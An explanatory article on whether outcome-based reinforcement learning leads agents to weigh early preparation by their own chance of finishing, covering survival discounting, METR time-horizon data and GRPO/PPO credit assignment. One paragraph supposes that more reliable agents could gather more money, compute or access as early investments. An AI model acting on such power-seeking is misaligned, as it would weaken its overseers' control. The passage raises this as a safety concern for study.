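# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning teach agents to weigh early investments by their own chance of finishing?

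## What does it mean to discount an investment by one's own risk of failing?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. AI companies use these methods to train language models to carry out long tasks, such as writing software, searching the web and operating a computer. In many of these tasks the reward comes only at the end, so an agent that often fails along the way will often get no benefit from its earlier preparations.

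Suppose a coding agent has to replace the payment code of an online shop, which takes about 50 steps. A step is one action, such as opening a file, editing a function or running a command. An episode is one complete attempt, from the first action to success, failure or cut-off. It is a truncated episode if a limit on steps or time stops the agent before it finishes. The agent's policy, here a language model, is its rule for choosing the next action. At the end, an automatic check gives an outcome reward of 1 if the shop works and 0 if it does not. Before changing the payment code, the agent could use five steps to write tests, which are small programs that check whether payments still go through. Writing the tests brings no reward in itself, but they help later if, say, an edit at step 40 breaks something and a test reveals it. This is an early investment, meaning an action that uses steps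 or adds risk now and helps only later in the episode.

An unreliable agent may make a fatal error, meaning one it never repairs, such as misreading the request and building the wrong thing. Its per-step reliability, s, is the probability that it gets through one step without such an error. If s is 0.98 and the steps are independent, the agent reaches step 40 without a fatal error in 0.98^40, or about 45%, of its attempts. In the other 55%, it has already failed and the help at step 40 makes no difference. An agent with s = 0.999 reaches step 40 without a fatal error 96% of the time. Although the tests and the shop are the same in both cases, the first agent can expect less than half as much benefit from that help. This reduction is the failure-risk discount. The discount alone doesn't determine whether the decision should change, since tests may also prevent fatal errors and skipping them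 has its own drawbacks.

### The discount factor as a chance of survival

Reinforcement learning can make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Designers often choose γ for mathematical convenience or stable training, but Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, interpret discounting in terms of the agent's chance of survival. If a risk-neutral agent survives until time t with probability S(t), it should value a reward r at that time at S(t) × r. When the risk per step is known and constant, S(t) is s^t, where s is the probability that the episode continues at each step, and γ equals s. Every policy then has exactly the same value (expected reward from a given point on) in a safe world where rewards shrink by γ^t as in a dangerous world where rewards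 keep their size but the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step.

*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (White, 2016) lets the discount vary from step to step and represents the end of an episode as a discount of zero. The return is the total reward from some point on, with each reward multiplied by all the discounts leading up to it, so a single zero removes every later reward. The same method works for the shop. The final reward is multiplied by 1 in an attempt without a fatal error and by 0 in an attempt with a fatal error at step 20, even if the agent works for another thirty steps on a change that can no longer pass. The smooth curve 0.98^t appears only in the average over many attempts, which training has to estimate from samples.

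The equivalence holds even when the risk changes from step to step. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) proved a version for episodes whose length follows any distribution with a finite mean, in which the right discount at step h is the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps. Their motivating case is an online platform whose visitors may leave at any time, and the learner can't affect when they leave. They contrast this with problems where the policy affects the distribution of episode length, and the equivalence no longer holds. A coding agent's fatal errors depend on what it does, including whether it writes tests. So s^t is a good first approximation to the failure-risk discount, but it omits the investment's effect on s.

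It also assumes that s is known. Usually it is not. An agent may find one codebase easy and the next full of traps, with little at step 1 to tell the two apart. Sozou worked out in 1998 what such uncertainty does to the discount, and Fedus and colleagues carry the result over to reinforcement learning. Write λ for the hazard rate, the risk of failing per unit of time, so that a known constant hazard gives S(t) = e^(−λt). If λ is unknown, the chance of survival is the average of e^(−λt) over its possible values. Suppose small hazards are more likely than large ones, with density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has mean k. Then

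S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is the hyperbolic discount that psychologists have measured in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. It falls quickly at first and then much more slowly than an exponential. With a known hazard of 0.05 per step, a reward 50 steps away is worth 8% of its face value. With an unknown hazard that is 0.05 on average, it is worth 29%.

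The gap arises because surviving longer is evidence of a lower hazard. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives how the belief about a constant but unknown hazard changes as time passes without a failure. In the case above, the expected hazard after t safe steps is k/(1 + kt), which falls from 5% per step at the start to 1.4% after 50 steps. It falls because an agent still on track at step 50 is probably working in one of the easy codebases, not because the codebase has become safer.

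Fedus and colleagues built a small environment, Pathworld, in which a wrong belief about the hazard has visible effects. The agent makes one choice among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i, so the paths with larger rewards are also more dangerous. The true hazard varied from episode to episode with k = 0.05. When the agent assumed the correct k, its estimates of the paths' values were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.002. The error rose to 0.493 when it assumed k = 0.1 and to 1.281 when it assumed k = 0.2. A single exponential discount tuned to make the agent choose the best path still misjudged the others. According to the formula, paths 4 and 5 tie for best, each worth 2.22 on average. An agent that assumes k = 0.2, four times the true value, will take path 2, which is worth 1.67, and lose a quarter of the available reward. An agent would lose the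 same amount if k = 0.2 had once been correct but it had since become reliable enough to lower k to 0.05.

### How AI agents fail as tasks get longer

The most widely used data on this come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives mostly software tasks to AI agents and skilled humans, and measures a task's length by how long the humans take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans, partly because they take fewer actions.

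Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple model fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. The model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task, which gives each agent a half-life. If an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, it succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the success rate. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured these lengths as 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the noise. If an agent takes 50 steps to do a one-hour task and succeeds half the time, its per-step reliability is 98.6%.

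Ord's suggested explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task, which would mean that agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, their predicted success rate at twelve hours would be about 6%, but their actual rate was above 20%.

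Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, κ, to Ord's model. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant, above 1 it rises with time, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model and for humans. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and put the typical κ for AI agents at about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. The table shows the success rates for each value of κ, assuming a 50% horizon of one hour.

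| Task length (human time) | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.6, typical AI agent | κ = 0.37, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The last row matters most for an early investment. Preparation that pays off only at the end of an eight-hour task is close to worthless to this agent under a constant hazard, but keeps about a tenth of its value under the falling hazard.

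It is less clear how firmly the data support a Weibull curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve fitted better for another seven. METR (2026) compared many curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally well. The curves differ at the extremes. According to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's.

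A harder problem is that the falling hazard may not describe what happens within a single attempt. METR records whether an agent passed or failed a whole task, not the step at which it went wrong, and the curves compare short tasks with long ones. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, would make the hazard appear to fall across the whole set, as it does in Sozou's average over unknown hazards. Hamilton adds that length and difficulty are so closely correlated in these tasks that the data cannot separate them.

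There is good evidence that agents' success rates often combine tasks they always complete with tasks they always fail. METR reports that on tasks of about two hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between runs only on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated runs across 228 tasks and 26 models. If the runs had been independent, with success rates set by task length alone, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. So a 50% success rate often means that the agent can do half the tasks and can't do the other half, and much less often that it has an even chance on each one. On a task that the agent always completes, there is no risk of failure to discount for. On a task that it always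 fails, preparation helps only if it removes the cause of the failure. A single average discount would be wrong for both kinds of task, and an agent could do better only if it had some indication of which kind it was facing.

An agent can also become much more reliable with the next round of training, and much less reliable when it moves from tidy tasks to messy ones. As of March 2026, METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about twelve hours, roughly twelve times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. On a one-hour task, that raises the success rate from about 50% to 94% with a constant hazard, or to 86% with κ = 0.6. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*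 (2026), growth is still exponential for some capabilities, but models are weaker where a task calls for judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google released on work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

### Three senses of "internalise"

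The claim that training leads an agent to internalise its own risk of failing could mean three different things, and the kind of evidence differs among them.

The discount could be a property of the training signal. An algorithm that learns from complete attempts, including failures, credits test-writing with a reward only in the attempts that succeed. If fatal errors ruin half of the attempts before the tests can help, the average credit already includes that loss, so nobody has to program the discount in. But this discount can still have little effect on the agent, for instance because the difference in credit is small compared with the noise.

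A stronger claim, about learned behaviour, is that the trained policy makes the investments that suit its failure rate. To test it, one could train agents on the same tasks at different levels of reliability and then compare the investments they make.

The most demanding claim concerns a self-estimate, the agent's own prediction of its probability of success, which the agent may state or researchers may read from the model's internal activations. In this sense, an agent has internalised its risk only if the estimate changes when its reliability changes, and its investments change as a result.

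An agent's behaviour can suit its chance of finishing even if the agent never estimates that chance. Home heating offers an analogy. Suppose that someone sets a heating timer in January by trying different durations until the house is comfortable, and settles on six hours a day. The weather shaped that setting, but the timer doesn't measure temperature, so it still runs the heating for six hours a day in April. A visitor in January could not tell from the running time whether the house had a timer or a thermostat, because a thermostat might also run the heating for six hours a day that month. The difference would show in April, when a thermostat would run it for less time.

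A policy that skips tests because skipping them succeeded more often during training works like the timer. Suppose engineers then improve its harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, limits and retries, and per-step reliability rises from 0.98 to 0.999. The language model hasn't changed, so the habit remains as a stale estimate, one that fitted the agent's reliability at some point in training but no longer does. An agent with a working self-estimate would start writing tests wherever the better odds made them worthwhile. Observing an agent at only one level of reliability can't show which kind it is, so the experiment has to change the reliability and hold the rest of the task fixed. Even then, some policies fall in between. A policy might have one habit for familiar programming languages and another for unfamiliar ones, like a timer with winter and summer settings,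 and adapt only to the changes that occurred in training.

The difference matters for AI safety. Gathering money, computing power or access is an early investment that would help with almost any long-term goal, but an agent that usually fails before it can use these resources gains little from them. If unreliability is part of what keeps agents from gathering resources, making them more reliable could lead them to gather more. This would happen soon after the improvement in an agent that tracks its own odds of finishing, but only after further training in one that follows fixed habits.

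## When should unreliability make an agent invest less, and when more?

An agent that is rewarded only for finishing usually shouldn't prepare less just because it is unreliable. It will often fail before the preparation can help, but skipping the preparation also achieves less, because the agent often fails on that path too.

The calculations below still assume that steps are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability s. An agent that needs n steps then succeeds with probability s^n, a formula that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) also derives. Some of the results change if the per-step failure rate is unknown.

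### Preparation that shortens the task

Suppose that k steps of preparation reduce the remaining work from n steps to m. In the example of the online shop, the agent might read the documentation first and then need fewer edits. It succeeds with probability s^n if it starts work immediately and s^(k+m) if it prepares. Preparing therefore raises its chance of success whenever k + m is less than n, whatever the value of s.

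If five steps of reading documentation cut the work from 50 steps to 40, an agent with s = 0.98 raises its success rate from 36.4% to 40.3%, and an agent with s = 0.999 raises its rate from 95.1% to 95.6%. Both should read it, but the less reliable agent gains much more. The gain is largest at about s = 0.979 and shrinks on either side, as the agent becomes almost certain to fail or to finish whether or not it reads.

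This rule holds even if the hazard isn't constant, as long as the chance of survival falls with each extra step. That includes the hyperbolic curve that results from an unknown hazard. But the rule assumes that a step of preparation is as risky as a step of work, and reading a file is usually safer than editing one. If reading carries half the risk per step, the agent should spend up to 20 steps on it to save ten steps of work. The limit depends on the ratio of the two risks, so making both kinds of step safer in the same proportion doesn't change it.

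### Preparation for a late obstacle

The tests in the shop example work differently. They don't shorten the task, but they make the agent more likely to get past something difficult near the end. Suppose that the obstacle comes after n steps of ordinary work, and that k steps of preparation raise the chance of passing it from a to b. The agent succeeds with probability s^n × a if it doesn't prepare and s^(k+n) × b if it does. Preparation pays if

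s^(k+n) × b > s^n × a, which simplifies to s^k > a/b.

The n steps before the obstacle cancel out because an all-or-nothing reward gives nothing before the end on either path. The risk of failing before the obstacle therefore reduces the expected gain from the tests and the expected loss from an error while writing them by the same factor. An agent with s = 0.98 gains less than half as much from help at step 40 as an agent with s = 0.999, but it also loses less from such an error, because the success put at risk was less than half as likely.

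Suppose an agent faces an obstacle after 100 steps, and spending five extra steps on tests raises its chance of passing from 60% to 90%. With s = 0.98, the agent gets through the first 100 steps only 13% of the time. The tests still raise its overall success rate from 8.0% to 10.8%, so it should write them. An agent that discounted only the benefit would wrongly skip the tests, because it would multiply the 30-point improvement by 0.13 to get 4 points and compare this with the 10% risk of a fatal error during the five extra steps.

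Reliability still matters through s^k, the chance of getting through the preparation. If the tests raised the chance of passing only from 85% to 90%, a/b would be 0.944. An agent with s = 0.98 gets through the five steps of preparation 90.4% of the time, which is below that threshold, so it should skip the tests. An agent with s = 0.999 gets through them 99.5% of the time and should write the tests. Unreliability can therefore be a reason to prepare less because the agent may fail while preparing, but how far away the benefit lies makes no difference.

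The cancellation is exact only if the hazard is constant and known. If the hazard is unknown, s^k must be replaced by the chance of surviving k more steps given that the agent survives the other n. Suppose the hazard averages 2% per step and follows the distribution behind the hyperbolic curve, with many easy tasks and a few very dangerous ones. For k = 5, this chance is 95.2% when n = 50 and 96.8% when n = 100, compared with about 90.5% for a known hazard of 2%. The case for preparing is therefore slightly stronger when the obstacle is more distant. An agent that survives 100 steps is probably on one of the easy tasks, and those are the only tasks on which the preparation could change the outcome. So when an agent can't tell which kind of task it faces, it should give most weight to the kind it can finish.

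### Preparation that makes every later step safer

Tests may also catch errors throughout the rest of the work, which raises s. Suppose five steps of preparation halve the error rate over the next 50 steps. An agent whose s rises from 0.98 to 0.99 increases its chance of success from 36% (0.98^50) to 55% (0.98^5 × 0.99^50). An agent whose s rises from 0.999 to 0.9995 increases its chance only from 95.1% to 97.0%.

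The less reliable agent gains almost ten times as much, but both should still prepare. If preparation removes a fraction f of the risk at every later step, it raises the success rate as long as k is less than f × n. With half of the risk removed and 50 steps to go, any agent should be willing to use up to 24 steps to prepare. The difference in gains matters when preparation uses other resources too. If the five steps used computing time worth 5 percentage points of success, the agent with s = 0.98 should still take them, but the agent with s = 0.999 should not. The fraction f may also be smaller for reliable agents, because the tests look for errors they no longer make. At f = 0.05, five steps of preparation would lower their success rate.

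The table compares the three kinds of preparation for a task that takes 50 steps without preparation. Each entry gives the success rate with no preparation, then with five steps of it.

| Effect of the preparation | s = 0.9 | s = 0.98 | s = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the remaining work to 40 steps | 0.5% → 0.9% | 36.4% → 40.3% | 95.1% → 95.6% |
| Raises the chance of passing a final obstacle from 60% to 90% | 0.31% → 0.27% | 21.9% → 29.6% | 57.1% → 85.2% |
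| Halves the error rate at every later step | 0.5% → 4.5% | 36.4% → 54.7% | 95.1% → 97.0% |

Only one of the nine entries shows a loss. An agent with s = 0.9 has a 41% chance of a fatal error during the preparation, which outweighs the better odds at the obstacle. Its gains from the other two kinds are small, so the benefit of preparing peaks at an intermediate reliability.

An agent can also improve its reliability by taking extra samples at each step instead of investing in advance. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that samples several answers at each step and accepts the first one to get a set number of votes ahead of the others. Suppose that the votes are independent and all the wrong ones agree. A lead of two votes then takes about 2.1 samples per step and cuts a 2% error rate to about 0.04%, which raises success on a 50-step task from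 36% to 98%. An agent with s = 0.999 would need almost as many samples but gain less than 5 percentage points. The lead needed to keep a 90% chance of completing the whole task grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The same holds for checks that let the agent go back and repair an error. Suppose a check takes as long as one step, catches every error, and sends the agent back to the previous check when it finds one. A stretch of j steps then takes j + 1 steps including the check, and the agent needs 1/s^j attempts at it on average. The total work is smallest with a check every 7 steps at s = 0.98 and every 31 steps at s = 0.999. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the best interval for language-model agents. When they tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it gave the interval with the lowest total cost for every cost of checking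 they tried. A program did the checks, and the costs did not include any model calls for checking.

Checks by people involve a similar trade-off. Confirming every step wastes the user's time, but if the user checks only at the end, an early error can mean redoing everything. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled this trade-off to choose when an agent should ask for confirmation, so as to minimise the expected time to finish the task. In their experiment with 48 participants, checks along the way cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end.

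### When the agent can keep part of the reward

Suppose now that the coding agent could either stop and earn half the reward by handing in a shop that accepts only card payments, or work for n more steps to earn the full reward. A fatal error during those steps would break what it already has. If s is its chance of getting through each step without a fatal error, continuing gives a higher expected reward only if s^n is greater than 0.5. The limit on n is therefore the agent's half-life in steps, which allows up to 34 more steps at s = 0.98, 68 at s = 0.99 and 692 at s = 0.999.

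Here the discount takes its familiar form. Nothing cancels, because the half reward is certain and only the full reward depends on surviving, so the whole distance to the full reward counts. This affects early investments too. Suppose the agent has 40 steps left and could spend five on preparation that cuts the rest to 32, for a total of 37. With an all-or-nothing reward, every agent should prepare. With the half reward available, an agent with s = 0.98 would finish 47% of the time if it prepared and 45% if it didn't. Both are below 50%, so it should hand in the shop as it is. An agent with s = 0.999 should prepare and go on.

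Patience is more worthwhile when the hazard is unknown. If the hazard averages 2% and follows the same distribution as before, the agent should continue when it has fewer than 50 steps left, compared with 34 when the hazard is known to be 2%.

Mathematicians call this kind of choice the burglar problem, which the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* attributes to Haggstrom (1966). A burglar can keep stealing or retire, but loses everything if caught. If β is the chance of getting away with each burglary and E[X] is the average haul, one more burglary turns loot L into β(L + E[X]) on average. This exceeds L only while L is below βE[X]/(1 − β), the stopping point derived in a later chapter, *Applications. Markov Models*. The burglar should retire once the loot reaches 49 average hauls at β = 0.98, or 999 at β = 0.999.

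An agent that can retry after a failure should take more risks with what it has than an agent with a single attempt. The same chapter treats a version in which a failure wipes out the accumulated gains but the player can start again, and each round costs c. If the gains per round follow an exponential distribution with mean μ and each round succeeds with probability p, the player should stop once the accumulated gains reach (μ/(1 − p)) × log(pμ/c). With p = 0.98 and c a tenth of the average gain, that threshold is 114 times the average gain, more than twice the burglar's 49.

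### Which tasks contain a failure-risk discount

The distance to a benefit matters when something else arrives earlier, or arrives whether or not the agent survives. Partial credit and a safe early exit both have this effect. So does a stream of rewards. Imagine an agent that earns one point for each customer request it handles, one per step, until a fatal error ends the episode. It could spend the first k steps on preparation, earning nothing, so that each request from step D onwards earns a fraction g more. With points counted after each step survived and the higher rate starting just after step D, this pays if

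g > (1 − s^k)/s^D.

With k = 5 and s = 0.98, the preparation has to raise later earnings by at least 22% to be worthwhile if those earnings begin after 40 steps, and by at least 72% if they begin after 100. With s = 0.999, about half a percent is enough in both cases. The distance D stays in the formula because the agent gives up early points that it would probably have received.

When each step carries a penalty, the distance to an obstacle matters again in pass-or-fail tasks. In the example of tests that raise the chance of passing an obstacle from 60% to 90%, suppose that writing them carries a penalty equal to 5 percentage points of success, whatever happens afterwards. Before that penalty, an agent with s = 0.98 gains 7.8 points from the tests if the obstacle comes after 50 steps but 2.8 if it comes after 100, so it should write them only for the nearer obstacle. An agent with s = 0.999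 gains more than 26 points at either distance, so it should write them in both cases.

A pure pass-or-fail task has no such discount over distance. Success depends only on how many steps each path takes, how risky those steps are and how likely the path is to get past the obstacles. Many training tasks look like this, but a length penalty or a discount factor below 1 makes slower success worth less. A lack of preparation is therefore not evidence that an agent has correctly learned about its own unreliability. When only passing or failing affects the reward, an unreliable agent that skips a useful shortcut is making an error.

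### Models in which actions change the risk

The formulas above describe one investment at a time. A general model has to let each action change the risk of termination, as in the games Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In those games, described in the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, play stops after each round with a probability that depends on the moves.

Planning researchers have since studied how an agent should behave if it may enter a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach its goal. A fatal error in a coding task puts the agent in such a state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) distinguishes two objectives. The first, MAXPROB, maximises the probability of reaching the goal and ignores all costs, as a pure outcome reward does. The second assigns a finite penalty D to failure and minimises the total expected cost.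 Under this objective, the agent may give up and accept the penalty once the expected cost of continuing reaches D.

In one of their examples, a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while a risky action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half of the time. MAXPROB always chooses the safe action. With D = 4, both actions cost 3 on average, and with a lower D the risky action is better. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) argues that policies that only minimise failure can be too conservative, and proposes minimising cost while keeping the probability of failure below a chosen limit. An agent trained only on success has the same weakness, since it would accept any amount of extra work for a tiny increase in its chance of success.

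*Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) uses a reward of 1 or 0 at the end and zero before it. It replaces the uniform discount with a survival probability for each state and treatment, as White's framework allows. The value of a treatment is then the patient's chance of a good outcome, so discounting that value further for the risk of death would count the risk twice.

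*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that an outside observer may switch off, such as a driving system whose passenger takes the wheel. Each action adds to a running cost C that the agent can't see. At each step, the observer ends the episode with probability 1/(1 + e^(b−C)), where a higher b means a more tolerant observer. The agent keeps the rewards it has earned but gets no more. Costs can be negative, so good behaviour early can make termination less likely at every later step. If b = 4 and C stays at zero, the risk is 1.8% per step and the agent survives 50 steps 40% of the time. One early action with a cost of −1 lowers the risk to 0.67% and raises survival to 71%.

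The method learns the costs from when episodes end, then uses the estimated chance of continuing as a discount that changes during the episode. In a driving game and a set of small video games, it did better than methods that applied a fixed penalty for being switched off. These agents come close to having an explicit self-estimate, because their policy takes the accumulated cost as an input. But the designers built that estimate in, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

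*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives every action a in state x a probability α(x, a) that the episode continues. The reward r becomes αr and the discount γ becomes γα, so a dangerous action reduces both the immediate reward and the weight on all later rewards. The designer chooses α from signals such as excessive force on a joint, so it need not equal the true chance of avoiding a breakdown.

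They also prove that adding a constant κ to the reward at every step adds exactly κ times the probability of survival to the suitably normalised objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning without termination, such a constant does not change which policy is best. Here it rewards the agent for keeping the episode going. Their simulated walkers receive 1 minus the effort used at each step, so the 1 already acts as a reward for staying within the limits. A coding agent given a small reward for every step it survives would likewise have a reason to avoid risky actions, even when a pure outcome reward would favour them because they offer the best chance of finishing the task.

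## How does a failed episode enter the value and advantage estimates?

When training includes failed attempts, the estimated value of an early action already reflects the agent's later errors. But common ways of scaling and averaging the attempts change that estimate, and some can reverse whether training makes an early investment more or less likely.

### Values that include later failures

The value V(x) of a state x is the expected final reward if the agent follows its current policy from there. Q(x, a) is the expected final reward if it first takes action a and then follows that policy. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount factor, both are probabilities of success. The advantage of action a is Q(x, a) − V(x), which is how much better the action is than what the agent does on average in that state.

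In the earlier example, tests help the agent past an obstacle after 100 steps. For an agent with a per-step reliability of 0.98, the Q-values at the first step are 10.8% with the tests and 8.0% without them. If it writes tests in half of its attempts, V is 9.4%, so the advantage is +1.4 percentage points for writing them and −1.4 for skipping them. For an agent with a reliability of 0.999, the Q-values are 81.0% and 54.3%, and the advantages are +13.4 and −13.4. The advantages have the right sign for both agents, but they are only about a tenth as large for the less reliable one.

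Policy-gradient methods turn advantages into training. For an attempt with final reward R, they change the model's parameters in the direction

Σ ∇ log π(a | x) × (R − b(x)),

where the sum runs over the steps of the attempt. Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The baseline b(x) may depend on the state but not on the action. If the attempt did better than the baseline, its actions become more likely, and if it did worse, they become less likely.

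*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. The probabilities of all possible actions in a state add up to 1, so they can't all rise or all fall. Adding the same amount to every action's score therefore has no effect on average.

Q(x, a) is the average reward over all attempts in which the agent took action a in state x. With V(x) as the baseline, the average update for that action is proportional to Q(x, a) − V(x). The learning is on-policy, so the current policy also chose every later action in those attempts, including the mistakes. If it often ruins the shop at step 20, that lowers the Q-value of writing tests at step 1. An algorithm that assumed perfect play after the first step would leave out this effect, and removing failed attempts from the data could hide it.

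The average also covers risks that the agent can't see. If easy and dangerous codebases look the same at step 1, the Q-value of writing tests averages over both in the proportions in which they occur in training. The easy ones have the most influence on the comparison with other actions, as they should, because the agent rarely finishes the dangerous ones.

### A group of eight attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, estimates advantages by having the model attempt the same problem several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and every action in the attempt gets that advantage. The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would double every advantage in the example below.

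Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the online shop. It writes tests first in four of them, and three of those succeed. It starts work immediately in the other four, and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5.

| First action | Successes (+0.5 each) | Failures (−0.5 each) | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests | 3 | 1 | +1.0 |
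| Start work immediately | 1 | 3 | −1.0 |

Of the attempts with tests, 75% succeeded, compared with 50% of all attempts. The difference, +0.25, is the group's estimate of Q − V, and it is the push towards writing tests per attempt.

The failed attempt with tests shows how the failure-risk discount gets into this estimate. Suppose its tests were sound, but at step 45 the agent deleted a file it couldn't restore. GRPO gives −0.5 to both the deletion and writing the tests. If the agent hadn't deleted the file and the attempt had succeeded, the average reward would have been 0.625 and the net push towards tests would have been +1.5. The unrelated failure reduced that push by a third. This reduction is justified because tests are worth less to an agent that sometimes deletes essential files after writing them. Over many groups, the same error also ruins attempts without tests, which reduces the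 measured difference between the two choices.

A single group is weak evidence, though. If tests made no difference and every attempt had a 50% chance of success, about one group in seven would still show a gap at least this large in favour of tests.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with 0/1 rewards, GRPO's update points from the average failed attempt towards the average successful one. Its size is the group's standard deviation times the difference between the two. In the example, three of the four successes began with tests, compared with one of the four failures, so the update makes writing tests more likely. If all eight attempts end the same way, the update is zero.

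All eight attempts start in the same state, and chance decides which of them begin with tests, so the comparison works like a small randomised experiment for the first action. By step 30 the attempts are in different states, but GRPO still compares them with the same average.

### What a critic changes

The main alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a critic, a second network that predicts value during the episode. In the failed attempt with tests, an accurate critic might estimate a 50% chance of success at the start, 75% once the tests exist, 90% just before the deletion and 0% after it. The changes of +0.25, +0.15 and −0.90 add up to −0.5, the number that GRPO assigns to every action in the attempt.

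A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the tests are blamed for the later failure. At λ = 0, each action gets only the change in value that immediately follows it, so the tests get +0.25 and the deletion gets −0.90. At λ = 1, which *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes as the unbiased version, each action gets the final reward minus the estimated value before it, so the tests get 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, as in GRPO. A critic therefore doesn't automatically protect an early investment from blame for a later failure. However, actions after the deletion get about zero with a critic, whereas GRPO would give them −0.5.

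*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that λ is often 0.95 in practice. A change in value d steps after an action then has a weight of 0.95^d in that action's advantage. At d = 40 the weight is 13%, so the tests in this example would keep a positive advantage. But training code for language models typically counts in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one agent step can contain hundreds of them, so the weight on anything several agent steps later is practically zero. The tests then get credit only if the critic has already learned that they help. If its estimate stays at 50% after the agent writes them, a success 40 agent steps later adds almost nothing to their advantage.

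A critic can also attribute success to the wrong cause. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, treats critics as predictors whose estimates may not measure an action's causal effect. Suppose an agent writes tests mostly in well-organised codebases. A critic that has learned to detect the tests but not the organisation would attribute the effect of both to the tests.

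Training a critic takes a lot of compute, which is one reason many developers use GRPO despite its crude credit assignment, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged 64 turns and about 131,000 tokens per attempt.

### Dividing by the group's spread

With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation of a group is largest when half of the attempts succeed, so dividing by it increases the advantages most in lopsided groups. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage rises from 0.875 to 2.65, and each failure's advantage goes from −0.125 to −0.38. In an evenly split group, the advantages become +1 and −1.

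The division gives very easy and very hard problems larger advantages than evenly split ones, but only for the rarer outcome in each group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the effect without this restriction. Bay and Yearick's identity implies that the whole update is largest for evenly split groups, given the same contrast between successes and failures. The update for the group with one success is 44% as large as for an evenly split group without the division, and 66% as large with it.

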